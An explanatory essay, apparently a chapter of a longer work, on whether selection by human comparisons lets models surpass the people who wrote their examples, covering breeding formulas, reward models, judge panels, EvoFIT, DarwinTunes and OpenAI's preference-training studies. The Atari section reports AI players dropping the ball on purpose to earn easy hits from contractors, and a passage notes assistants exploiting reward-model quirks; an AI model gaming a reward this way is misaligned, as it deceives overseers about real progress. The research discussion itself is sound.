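An annotator who picks the better of two poems doesn't change either, so any improvement has to come from what happens before and after the choice. Premise 4 of the ceiling argument is that comparisons can become a signal that improves a model. The mechanism is old, and animal breeders have a formula for how much it can achieve.

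A language model chooses its tokens partly at random. If it writes the periodic-table poem 16 times, it will produce 16 different poems, some better than others. A judge picks the best one, and training makes the model more likely to write poems like it. The next 16 drafts are better on average, and the judge picks again. A dairy farmer can raise milk yields in a similar way, by breeding from the cows that give the most milk, without knowing how cows produce it.

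### What one pick is worth

Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, gives the breeders' formula as intensity times accuracy times spread. For a judge who picks the best of n drafts, it becomes:

expected gain = judge accuracy × e(n) × spread of quality

The gain is how much better the picked draft is than an average one. The spread is the standard deviation of quality among the drafts, and e(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. Since e(n) is 0.56 for two drafts, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for 16, each extra draft adds less than the one before.

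*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) gives a short proof. It measures the judge's scores in standard deviations from their average, then splits each draft's quality into the judge's accuracy times the score and a remainder unrelated to the score. Because the judge picks by score alone, the remainder of the picked draft is zero on average. The picked draft has the highest of n scores, which is e(n) on average, and multiplying this by accuracy and spread gives the gain.

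The proof assumes that the drafts are independent and that quality and scores jointly follow a bell curve. Reddy and Karmakar ran simulations that met these assumptions, with up to 16,384 drafts. The gains differed from the formula's predictions by at most 0.011 of the spread, and by at most 0.007 in a larger run. These results confirm the algebra, but real drafts and judges may not fit the assumptions.

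On more realistic tasks, the formula's predictions were often wrong. In an artificial programming language, a scoring program with an accuracy of about 0.5 chose among 4,096 candidates. Its picks were 32% as good as a perfect judge's, while the formula implies at least 50%. AI judges that read Python programs without running them had an accuracy of only 0.12, yet their picks out of 32 were 74% as good as a perfect judge's. This was partly because many of the programs were good to begin with. The judges also gave crude scores, so their correlation with quality understated their ability to find a good program. More accurate judges still gained more in every test, so the formula is a useful rough guide.

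A judge with an accuracy of 0.5 puts two drafts in the right order two times in three, about as often as listeners could tell a competition winner from an eliminated pianist. Poor accuracy is hard to make up for with more drafts. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, calculate that a judge who orders 61.5% of pairs correctly would need 907 candidates to match one who orders 79.4% correctly and sees only eight. A judge who is wrong more often than right has an accuracy below zero, and selection then makes the drafts worse.

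The picked draft will usually look better than it is. Suppose the judge's scores are true quality plus random error, with an accuracy of 0.5. The top score among 16 drafts would be about 3.5 spreads above the average, but the draft itself would be only 0.88 spreads better than average, so three quarters of its apparent lead is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than the models' accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, they were 1 to 5 points higher. A developer who measures progress by the same scores used to pick the drafts will therefore overestimate it.

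### Passing the best writer

Suppose writers' work has an average quality of 0 and a spread of 1, and a model trained on their demonstrations writes drafts with the same average and spread. The best of 16 writers would be at about 1.77. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.5 who picks from 16 drafts gains 0.5 × 1.77 × 1, or about 0.88. Training then raises the model's average to the level of the picks, and the process repeats.

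| After round | Model's average if accuracy stays at 0.5 | Model's average if accuracy falls to 0.25, then 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 1.32 |

In the middle column, the model matches the best writer after two rounds and is well ahead after three, although the annotator never wrote anything and ranked one pair in three in the wrong order. Repeating the process matters more than the number of drafts. Three rounds use 48 drafts, but picking once from 48 would gain only about 1.1.

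The middle column also assumes that the spread stays at 1. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) notes that the breeders' formula strictly covers only the first generation, because selection changes the variation available to later ones. If a model imitated its picked drafts exactly, its spread would similarly shrink, by a rough calculation to 0.91 after one round and 0.84 after two. The annotator would also become slightly less accurate, because the drafts would differ less while the annotator's errors stayed the same size. The total after three rounds would be about 2.3 instead of 2.65, which is still better than the best writer.

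A larger loss of accuracy does more damage. In the last column, annotators judge ordinary drafts as well as before, but they get worse as drafts exceed their own level, until they can only guess. The model ends up better than about 90% of the writers' work but never matches the best writer, even with further rounds. The ceiling argument therefore depends on whether people can rank work that is better than their own, as the example of the weak essayist suggested.

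Breeders rarely have this problem. In one of Walsh's examples, a breeder with an accuracy of 0.5 who keeps the top 5% of each generation moves the average by five standard deviations in ten generations. Accuracy does not have to fall as the cows improve, because a farmer can measure a record milk yield as accurately as a poor one, whereas an annotator has no instrument for measuring poems.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, reach a similar conclusion about reward models. They calculated what happens when a reward model reverses the order of some answers. If it reverses the best answers, training may help at first, but the trained model's results collapse as training continues. If it ranks the best 10% correctly and reverses all the others, the results soon come close to the best possible.

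They also trained a small language model with rubrics written by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refined some of the rubrics by comparing two great answers, and others by comparing two good ones. On health questions, the model trained with the rubrics from great answers beat a stronger model 26.5% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the rubrics from good answers. The rubrics from great answers also did better on the other three sets of questions, by 0.3 to 3.3 points. GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons too, which weakens the evidence, but the rubrics from great answers led to a higher score on a health benchmark with criteria from experts as well.

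The "best" answers here are the best the current model can write. Early in training, an annotator may be able to write equally good ones, so ranking them takes no special ability. Ranking becomes difficult once even the model's ordinary drafts are better than the annotator's. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a model seldom writes its best answers. Annotators who compare random drafts will therefore see few pairs in which both are excellent, even if they could judge such pairs well.

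### From choices to scores

Annotators make choices, but selecting from many drafts requires scores. The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices from scores, and developers can use it in reverse to find the scores that best explain the annotators' choices.

Suppose poem A beats poem B in 30 of 40 comparisons, and B beats C in 30 of 40. Odds of three to one correspond to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1 points. If C has a score of 0, B gets 1.1 and A gets 2.2. The model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

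A program can find the scores by starting every poem at the same score and going through the comparisons one by one. After each comparison, it raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability, under the current scores, of the opposite result. If a poem has a 95% chance of winning under those scores, a loss moves both poems' scores 19 times as far as a win would.

A reward model computes its scores from the text, so when an annotator chooses one poem over another, training also changes the scores of similar poems. This lets the reward model combine many unreliable choices. If thousands of pairs of poems differ only in whether the elements are in the right order, and annotators choose the correct poem 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score the correct order about 0.4 points higher. That difference is small, but a program that always keeps the higher-scoring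 draft will now choose the correct order every time.

A reward model can therefore be more accurate than the people who trained it. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) lists this among the known effects of removing random error from judgments. But the annotators' bad habits also become more consistent. If they choose a padded answer over a concise one 60% of the time, the reward model will choose the padded one every time.

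*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) points out that reward models also give different scores to equally good answers. Picking the highest-scoring answer then rewards something irrelevant to quality, and with enough training the assistant can learn to exploit it.

### More judges

A developer can also reduce random error by having several annotators judge the same pair and taking a majority vote. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the consequences in 1785. If the judges are independent, the majority is right this often:

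| Number of judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

Twenty-five people who each judge only slightly better than chance can judge well together. This is a more exact version of Aristotle's case for letting a crowd judge music and poetry. But when most people favor the wrong answer, as in the last column, a larger crowd is more likely to choose it than a smaller one.

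The calculation depends on the judges making their mistakes independently, because averaging removes only the part of an error that differs from judge to judge. The example poem in the Llama 2 paper attributes a property of nitrogen to oxygen. If some annotators miss this because they are tired or careless, others will probably catch it. But if most annotators believe that air is mainly oxygen, adding more of them will only confirm the mistake.

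Arbuzov uses a standard formula to show how little a panel may add:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation between their errors)

Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only as much as 1.1 independent judges would. Averaging their verdicts still cuts random error to 29% of a single judge's. The panel is therefore much more consistent than one judge, but almost as biased.

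Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this by having nine AI models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

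Human panels seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people's votes are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions. But the study took the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer, so any mistake that most of them made would count as correct. The estimate therefore leaves out the shared errors that matter most for the ceiling argument.

Shared errors also limit the gain from selection. Suppose the developer averages the scores of 25 annotators, each with an accuracy of 0.5. If their errors are independent and unrelated to quality, the panel's accuracy is about 0.94, and picking the highest-scoring of 16 drafts gains 1.67. If half of the variance in each annotator's errors is shared with the others, the panel's accuracy is only about 0.63 and the gain is 1.1, which adding more annotators would hardly raise.

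### What no draft contains

Even a perfect judge can choose only from the drafts it is given. If all 16 poems put boron before beryllium, no choice among them can teach the model the right order. The formula leaves out this limit because its bell curve has no upper end, which implies that the model will eventually produce a draft of any quality if it writes enough of them.

Repeated selection can still move a population far beyond its original range. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* describes an experiment in Illinois that began in 1896 with maize containing 4–6% oil and 8–12% protein. After 100 generations of selection, one line had 20% oil and another had 32% protein. These gains also depended on crossing, which combines gene variants from different plants, and mutation, which adds new ones. Walsh explains that breeders who instead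 pick the best from a set of clones can make a larger gain in the first generation, but they use up much of the variation that later gains require.

Training on picked drafts may work somewhat like crossing. If one picked poem has the elements in the right order and another has clean rhymes, training makes both features more likely, and a later draft may combine them even though no earlier one did. People have also used repeated selection to produce pictures and music that they could not have made by hand. But if no draft ever has the right order, the judge cannot reward it. A single poem written by a person can solve this by showing the model an order it would not have tried. That is one advantage of starting with demonstrations, as the InstructGPT team did.

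## What have people produced by selection that they could not make by hand?

Most witnesses to a crime could not draw a recognisable picture of the offender's face, but some can produce one by repeatedly picking the best likenesses from a screen. Website visitors have evolved dance music from noise in much the same way, and researchers have taught a simulated robot to do backflips by comparing video clips. These projects relied on the choices of real people, whose errors may not follow the pattern a mathematical formula assumes.

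### Picking a face

When police want a picture of an offender, the witness traditionally describes the face to a trained operator, who assembles it from a library of photographed eyes, noses and mouths. According to *EvoFIT* (Frowd, Hancock and Carson, 2004), this works badly because people see a face as a whole, so a witness may notice that a picture looks wrong without knowing which part to change. When witnesses work from memory, other people recognise the pictures, called composites, about 20% of the time at best.

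Frowd and colleagues built a program, EvoFIT, that lets the witness choose among whole faces. They started with photographs of 72 young white men and marked 240 points on each, such as the outline of the nose. A statistical method called principal component analysis then reduced each face to two lists of numbers, one for its shape and one for its texture, meaning its pattern of light and dark. Changing any number a little changes the whole face a little, and a random set of numbers gives a plausible new face. A session goes as follows:

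1. The witness chooses a hairstyle, which all the faces share.
2. The program shows 18 random face shapes, and the witness picks about six that look most like the offender. The witness then does the same with textures.
3. The program combines the chosen shapes and textures, and the witness names the best face overall.
4. The program breeds a new set from the chosen faces. Each new face mixes the numbers of its parents, and the program replaces about one number in ten with a random one. The best face gets twice as many chances to be a parent as the others, and it also reappears unchanged in the next set.
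5. The witness picks again, and the process repeats until the likeness is good enough.

Frowd and colleagues looked for good settings by replacing the witness with a program that picked the faces closest to a known target. The faces improved faster when the program picked fewer per round, down to four, as breeders would expect from stronger selection.

Witnesses can also ask for specific changes, which the new faces inherit. In a British investigation into a series of sexual offences, a victim reached what she considered a very good likeness after three rounds. She also had the eyes moved closer together, and a sketch artist had drawn the hair.

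### No older faces to choose from

In EvoFIT's first test, 30 people used it to make composites of famous men from memory, and another 30 used E-FIT, a system that assembles faces from features. Other people correctly named 10% of the EvoFIT composites and 17% of the E-FIT ones. Frowd and colleagues blamed EvoFIT's lower score on the photographs it had learned from, which were all of young men and made it hard to select a middle-aged face. The famous men were 47 years old on average, but people who saw the EvoFIT composites guessed an average age of about 32.

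The developers then chose younger targets. When the person making the composite could look at a photograph of the target, people named 25% of the composites, about the same rate another team had found for E-FIT. In two more realistic experiments, participants saw a stranger's face and waited two days before making the composite. EvoFIT beat the feature systems in both, but people named only 3.6% of its composites in one and 8.5% in the other.

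Much of the later improvement came from changing what witnesses looked at. *A Decade of Evolving Composite Techniques* (Frowd, Erickson et al., 2015) explains that people who have seen a stranger rely heavily on the hair and other outer features, whereas people recognise someone they know mainly from the eyes, nose and mouth. Witnesses were therefore choosing faces partly by features that matter less to the people who have to name them. People named 25% of the composites when the developers blurred the outer features during selection, and 45% when they hid those features until near the end. It also helped if witnesses first judged the whole face, for example how honest it looked. This suggests that a developer can sometimes get better judgments from the same people by hiding a misleading feature.

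### Witnesses and sketch artists

The 2015 paper pools 23 studies, in which people made 6,464 attempts to name a composite. It concludes that EvoFIT composites were over four times more identifiable than those from feature systems or sketch artists. That figure refers to odds. The odds of a correct name were 7.4 times as high for EvoFIT as for feature systems, and 4.6 times as high as for sketches. The difference in the percentage of composites named is smaller:

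| Method | Named, as estimated by the statistical model | Named, simple average after a delay of a day or more |
|---|---|---|
| EvoFIT | 56.0% | 29% |
| Sketch artist | 21.7% | 12% |
| Feature system | 14.7% | 3% |

The middle column adjusts for differences between the studies, such as how long witnesses waited. Its figure for EvoFIT looks too high, because only one of the 20 EvoFIT results reached 56%, and in that one, participants made their composites straight after seeing the face. The last column averages the results in which participants had a standard interview and waited at least a day, as real witnesses usually do. EvoFIT still does much better, but this comparison is also unfair because the studies used different targets and delays. In the one study that compared EvoFIT directly with a feature system, people named 21.6% of the EvoFIT composites and 4.1% of those made with the feature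 system.

All the data came from universities where EvoFIT's developers had worked, and the analysis left out early versions of the program, including the one that did worse than E-FIT. A rival program, EFIT-V, also evolves faces from a witness's choices. In the only EFIT-V study that Frowd and colleagues found suitable, people named 20.3% of the composites made after a short delay, no better than for feature systems in similar conditions. Selection evidently doesn't guarantee a good likeness, and details such as blurred hair may account for much of EvoFIT's advantage.

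The sketch artists were skilled, but they had never seen the face and worked from the witness's description. The comparison with them suggests that a witness can get more of what they remember into a picture by choosing than by describing. It doesn't show that people who cannot draw judge faces better than people who can.

By the last rounds, every face on the screen is probably a better likeness than the witness could draw, and the witness still has to choose the closest. EvoFIT therefore shows people ranking work that is better than they could produce, which they can do because they have seen the original face. But witnesses in the first experiment were poor at predicting how recognisable their composites would be. Their estimates of the likeness had a correlation of only 0.26 with how often people named the composite, which was too weak to rule out chance.

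### Dance music from noise

MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, used a program called DarwinTunes to test whether listeners could breed new music, even though it has no original to copy. According to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection*, the program kept a population of 100 eight-second loops of sound. Website visitors rated the loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!". Once they had rated a batch of 20, the program paired up the ten most popular loops and mixed the computer code of each pair, with some random changes, to make 20 new ones.

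Over 2,513 generations, 6,931 listeners turned the noise into something that one of the researchers, Armand Leroi, compared to electronic dance music. Inside Science reports 85,533 ratings and 50,480 loops, so the average loop got fewer than two ratings. Selection worked even though one stranger's opinion of an eight-second clip is probably not very reliable.

Listeners later rated loops from different generations side by side. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, the loops' appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. The clarity of the chords and the complexity of the rhythms levelled off at about the same time. The researchers estimated that more appealing loops were possible, and they looked for the obstacle with the Price equation, which splits any change between generations into two parts:

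change in average appeal = gain from choosing the parents + average difference between offspring and their parents

Suppose the chosen loops are half a point more appealing than the average loop, but their offspring are half a point less appealing than their parents. The next generation would be no better than the last, even if people choose well. MacCallum and colleagues found that something like this explained most of the slowdown. Mixing two good loops may have separated parts that sounded good together, such as a bass line and its chords. Random changes were perhaps also more likely to spoil an intricate loop than a simple one.

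DarwinTunes stopped improving because its new loops fell short of the ones listeners had picked, so the listeners' taste was probably not the main thing holding the music back. By contrast, the breeders' calculation for a language model assumed that training raises the average draft to the level of the picked ones.

The listeners rated loops well enough to get from noise to pleasant music, but it is unclear how many of them could have written better loops themselves. The researchers compared generations of loops with each other, not with a composer's work. Leroi said that the music was danceable but that nobody would want to listen to it all night. At eight seconds a loop, the ratings took about 190 hours of listening. A competent composer could presumably have written many better loops in that time. The designers also helped the listeners by building in four beats to the bar and the Western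 12-note scale.

In *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution* (2012), Claidière, Kirby and Sperber object that DarwinTunes exaggerates the importance of selection in real music. Its changes were rare and random, so only the listeners' choices could give the music a direction. Real musicians change a tune to suit their own habits and tastes, often without meaning to. Kirby and colleagues had already shown a similar effect in language. When people learned an artificial language and passed it on to new learners, the languages came to share some fundamental properties of real ones, although nobody selected the better versions.

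The finding that selection improved the loops still holds, since the program's random changes had no direction of their own, but this objection makes the finding harder to apply to writing. A language model's drafts already follow patterns it learned from human writers, so their quality depends heavily on those writers as well as on the annotators who choose among the drafts. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a later review of research on musical change, reaches a similar conclusion and recommends studying the makers of music along with its audience.

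### A backflip in under an hour

Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the same idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train AI systems on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. One task was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. To demonstrate it, a person would have to control the force at each of Hopper's joints from moment to moment.

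The researchers instead watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which looked more like a backflip. They could also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare. The reward model scored each moment of a clip and added up the scores. It also allowed for a 10% chance that any answer was random, because people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. The robot trained on these scores while the researchers were still comparing clips.

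Hopper learned to do one backflip after another from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, but for most of the paper's standard tasks they used contractors who were given only a one- or two-sentence description of each task. On some of those tasks, systems trained on people's choices did better than systems trained on the task's real score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the choices may have guided learning better, perhaps by giving credit for partial success.

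Hardly anyone could have made Hopper flip at all by controlling its joints by hand, so even its clumsy flips were better than the judges could have produced. The judges still ranked the flips well enough to improve them. But most people know what a backflip looks like, and a fall is easy to see. The case shows that people can rank work they could not produce when all the difficulty is in producing it.

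The team also tried to get a backflip by writing a formula for the score. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* reports that this took two hours, compared with an hour of judging, and produced a backflip that was "a lot less elegant". The comparison is useful because the same team tried both methods. However, the team also judged which backflip was more elegant, and one of the robots had been trained on the team's own preferences. A specialist with more time might also have written a better formula.

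Two backflips in one jump were harder to teach, because a score for each moment cannot reflect how many times the robot has already turned. *Preference Transformer* (2023) solved this with a reward model that takes earlier moments into account. Hopper learned the double backflip from 300 comparisons with this model, but failed to learn it with the older kind. People could presumably see the second turn, so the difficulty was in converting their choices into scores. Judges also need varied attempts to choose from. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combines comparisons with demonstrations, which help when random movements are too similar for comparisons to convey much.

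### The grille that was missing

Current AI systems can turn a single picture of an object into a 3D version, but they often leave parts out. In *Grounding Generative Verification in 3D Content*, Li, Lin and Ye (2026) measured how much selection could help. For each of 40 pictures, they listed seven facts that the 3D version had to match. Two AI systems then made eight versions each per picture, and several people checked all 16 against the facts.

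A version picked at random matched all seven facts 26.7% of the time. Picking the best version by the human checks raised this to 90.0%, or 85.0% if the object also had to look like the picture and have no severe defects. Versions picked by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, matched all seven facts 55.0% of the time.

The same human checks served both to pick the versions and to decide whether they were right, so the 90.0% is an upper limit on what selection could achieve, not a measure of how well one person chooses. In a separate test in the paper, people were right 87.8% of the time when they checked whether 3D content met a single requirement.

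For the other 10% of pictures, none of the 16 versions was right. That is more than bad luck would explain. If every version had an independent 26.7% chance of success, the chance that all 16 would fail is:

(1 − 0.267)^16 ≈ 0.7%

So some pictures must have been much harder than others, and the systems probably kept making the same mistakes on them. Extra versions would then help less than you would expect from the average success rate.

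Li and colleagues tried correction on eight other cases in which the first version had something wrong. A person identified what was missing from each version and guided the system to redo the object or edit part of it. For example, one object lacked a grille on its side. The second version removed a flaw in the surface but left the grille incomplete, and another edit completed it. Correction satisfied all seven facts in all eight cases, while picking the best of eight independent versions did so in only three. But two of the corrected objects still had a severe defect or no longer looked enough like the picture.

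Eight cases are too few to estimate how often correction works, but they show how it differs from selection. A person who asks for a grille supplies information that may be absent from every available version, much as the victim did when she had the eyes moved closer together. The people in this study checked specific facts, so it gives little evidence about whether they could rank two excellent 3D objects. Li and colleagues compared the results with random picks and with an AI judge's picks, but not with what a skilled 3D artist would have made from the same pictures.

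## Do assistants trained on preferences outdo the people who wrote the examples?

If the ceiling argument is right, learning from people's comparisons can make a model better than the people who wrote its demonstrations, which imitation alone cannot do. OpenAI tested this on written work between 2020 and 2022, in three projects that led up to ChatGPT. More recently, researchers have compared AI systems with tutors, scientists, trained fiction writers and professionals in dozens of other occupations.

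It matters whose work the model beat and who judged the comparison. A model might write better than a typical annotator but worse than an expert. And a preference for a model's legal advice over a lawyer's is stronger evidence if the judges are other lawyers than if they are untrained readers.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

People who write long Reddit posts often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used these summaries as demonstrations in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained some models only to imitate the summaries, and trained others further on people's comparisons of summaries. Contractors then read a model's summary beside the Reddit user's own and picked the better one.

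The contractors preferred a preference-trained model's summaries to the human-written examples 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the examples, the figure was 43%. Only the preference-trained model outdid the people who wrote the examples, as the ceiling argument would lead us to expect.

However, the preference-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about five percentage points of the advantage, and their best model still won about 65% of the time after that correction. The model also did well on news articles, although all the comparisons had been about Reddit posts. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that annotators rated news summaries from 1 to 7, and that the model's summaries scored higher than human-written ones after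 a correction for length.

Reddit users write their summaries for free and probably in a hurry, so they are not hard to beat. A contractor who spent ten minutes on a summary might have beaten both the user and the model. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they had not been able to collect a comparable set of high-quality demonstrations, so we don't know how well a model trained to imitate better examples would have done.

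### 64 tries at an answer

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tested their model against stronger human writers. They built a simple text browser that either a person or a version of GPT-3 could use to search the web, quote passages and write a paragraph-long answer with references. Most of the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", such as why people decided that certain words were "bad". A pool of 56 contractors, most of them with a university degree, supplied about 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. A demonstration took them about 15 minutes and a comparison about ten. Comparing therefore took less time than writing, as Karpathy argued, but only about a third less.

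In the best system, the model first learned to imitate the demonstrations. It then wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. Contractors preferred the picked answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The comparison was fair in several ways, since both kinds of answer had references and a similar style, and the instructions for writing answers were much like those for judging them. This is the most direct of OpenAI's three tests of the ceiling argument, because the same pool of people supplied the demonstrations and the comparisons.

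In a second test, people preferred the system's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues removed the references, hired new contractors and gave them only brief instructions. The researchers consider this result less meaningful, partly because many Reddit answers take little effort and partly because an answer's facts are hard to check without references.

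They also compared versions of the system with each other. The 64-answer version beat the plain imitation model 68% of the time. Another version, which used the reward model's scores to retrain the model by reinforcement learning, beat the imitation model 58% of the time. With the Bradley–Terry formula, these figures give a rough idea of how each version would have done against the demonstrators:

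| Version | Score relative to the demonstrators | Wins against the demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | −0.51 | 37% (estimate) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | −0.19 | 45% (estimate) |
| Best of 64 answers from the imitation model | +0.24 | 56% (measured) |

If the estimates are right, retraining the model on the reward model's scores closed more than half of the gap between the model and the demonstrators but did not take it past them. The system passed them only when it wrote 64 answers for each one a person wrote and the reward model chose among them. If 64 people had answered each question and the reward model had chosen among their answers, the chosen answers would probably have beaten a typical demonstration too.

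Nakano and colleagues argue that the 56% win rate suggests human feedback was essential, because they would not expect imitation alone to win more than half the time. They concede that imitation could do so if the model made fewer random mistakes than the people it copied. They also found that careful tuning of the imitation model closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the reinforcement learning version. A study that tunes its imitation model less carefully will make preference training look better than it is.

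The contractors checked whether a reliable reference supported a claim or whether it was common knowledge, which is much easier than researching whether the claim was true. The system did about as well as the demonstrators on factual accuracy, so its small lead presumably came from other qualities, such as how useful the answers seemed.

### InstructGPT and its rivals

InstructGPT is the best known of the three projects, but it provides the least evidence on whether a model can outdo the people who wrote its examples. Ouyang and colleagues tested it mainly against other models. Annotators preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included some example answers. GPT-3 also lost to a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth its size.

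GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, so these results mostly show that it was bad at following instructions. A more relevant baseline is the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained only on demonstrations. Annotators also preferred InstructGPT to that model, which is evidence that training on comparisons helped. But the model trained on demonstrations may have been worse than the people who wrote them, as its counterpart in the summary project was, so InstructGPT could have beaten it without outdoing those people.

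Annotators might also favour a model that has learned their own tastes. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) describes how a second group joined the original annotators, who came from Upwork and Scale AI, to evaluate the finished models. The second group had supplied none of the training data, yet it preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did.

The imitation model also benefited from human judgment. Ouyang and colleagues trained it on the demonstrations 16 times over. After the first pass, further training made it worse at predicting new demonstrations, but people liked its answers more. The version that best predicted what a person would write evidently did not give the best answers.

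### The game tester who lost at Pong

Video games have scores, so researchers can measure how well a system plays without relying on judges. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained AI players on nine games. An expert game tester supplied the demonstrations. In most runs, a program replaced the human annotator and chose whichever short clip earned more points.

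Adding these comparisons to the demonstrations produced better players than imitation alone in seven of the nine games. The AI players rarely passed the tester, however. The table gives average scores for runs that used the most comparisons:

| Game | Tester | AI player |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 |
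| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 |

In the other three games, the AI player's average was also lower than the tester's. A negative score at Pong means the tester lost to the computer on average, so beating the tester's score there was not difficult. Where the tester played well, training on comparisons often improved on imitation, but the AI player still scored far below the tester. The demonstrator's skill did not limit these players, because they never came close to it.

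Poor demonstrations did hurt performance in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it, but the tester never did this. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues automatically added comparisons that rated the tester's clips above the AI player's early ones. This helped in three games where points are hard to find, but in Breakout it taught the reward model to give mediocre play high scores.

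Ibarz and colleagues also replaced the program with human contractors. The results were better in Beamrider and similar in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the AI player sometimes dropped the ball on purpose to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked the character down for dying, which costs no points, and the AI player became passive. The contractors also made plain mistakes in about 5–10% of comparisons.

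The contractors saw only 1.7 seconds of play at a time, and a person watching a whole game would probably have noticed that dropping the ball is a bad idea. But the result is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from the backflip experiment, where the goal was whatever the judges considered a good flip. When the goal is separate from the judges' opinion, they can see everything in a clip and still reward the wrong thing.

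### Professionals judging professionals

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) is a much larger comparison between models and experts. It consists of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and completed them. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the human work with a model's, without knowing which was which.

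In September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 that December, and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Counting ties inflates these figures, since two equally good lawyers who tied on a fifth of the tasks would each win or tie 60% of the time. GPT-5.4 is well above that, and experts now judge its work to be at least as good as an expert's on most of these tasks.

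GDPval's tasks come with full instructions, whereas a lawyer often has to find out what the client wants. Appearance may also have affected the results, since Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting. The experts compared one human version with one model version, so GDPval tests whether they can recognise better work, but not whether they can rank two model versions that are both better than their own.

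Smaller studies have looked at particular kinds of writing. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 35 people with teaching experience the openings of 210 pairs of tutoring conversations about school mathematics. In each pair, one tutor was a person with teaching experience and the other was a system based on GPT-4. An AI model played the student in both. The judges did not know AI was involved. They rated the system significantly better on empathy, conciseness and helping students find the answer themselves. Its lead on keeping students engaged was not significant.

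The judges often disagreed with each other. They saw only the first five turns of each conversation, which may explain why they found the system more concise even though its full conversations had more turns than the human tutor's in 135 of the 210 pairs. The system also had software around GPT-4 to stop it from approving wrong answers. Without such protection, the newer GPT-4o ran into problems on six of 30 exercises. The study did not measure how much students learned, and a tutor who seems kind and clear may not be the one whose students learn most.

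Experts also seem to like AI editing. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 improve passages from research papers on language technology. Twenty researchers in the field then compared the originals with the edited versions on a scale from 0 for no preference to 2 for the strongest preference. The edited versions were ahead by 0.44 on clarity and 0.25 on how exciting they were to read. The difference of 0.08 on trustworthiness was too small to rule out chance. In interviews afterwards, five of the researchers were generally negative about AI writing, although the ratings as a whole favoured it. The model started from scientists' ideas and complete drafts, so this is evidence that it can improve an expert's prose but doesn't show that it can write a better paper.

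### Ordinary answers and a polished script

A model's lead over ordinary internet users can be modest. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked 100 annotators whether they would rather like or endorse a model's answer to a question or a real answer from Zhihu, Quora or Reddit. The annotators chose the model's answer in 60.4% of 134 pairs. They thought the real answer looked more human in 93.3% of pairs, which means that many of them preferred an answer they suspected a machine had written.

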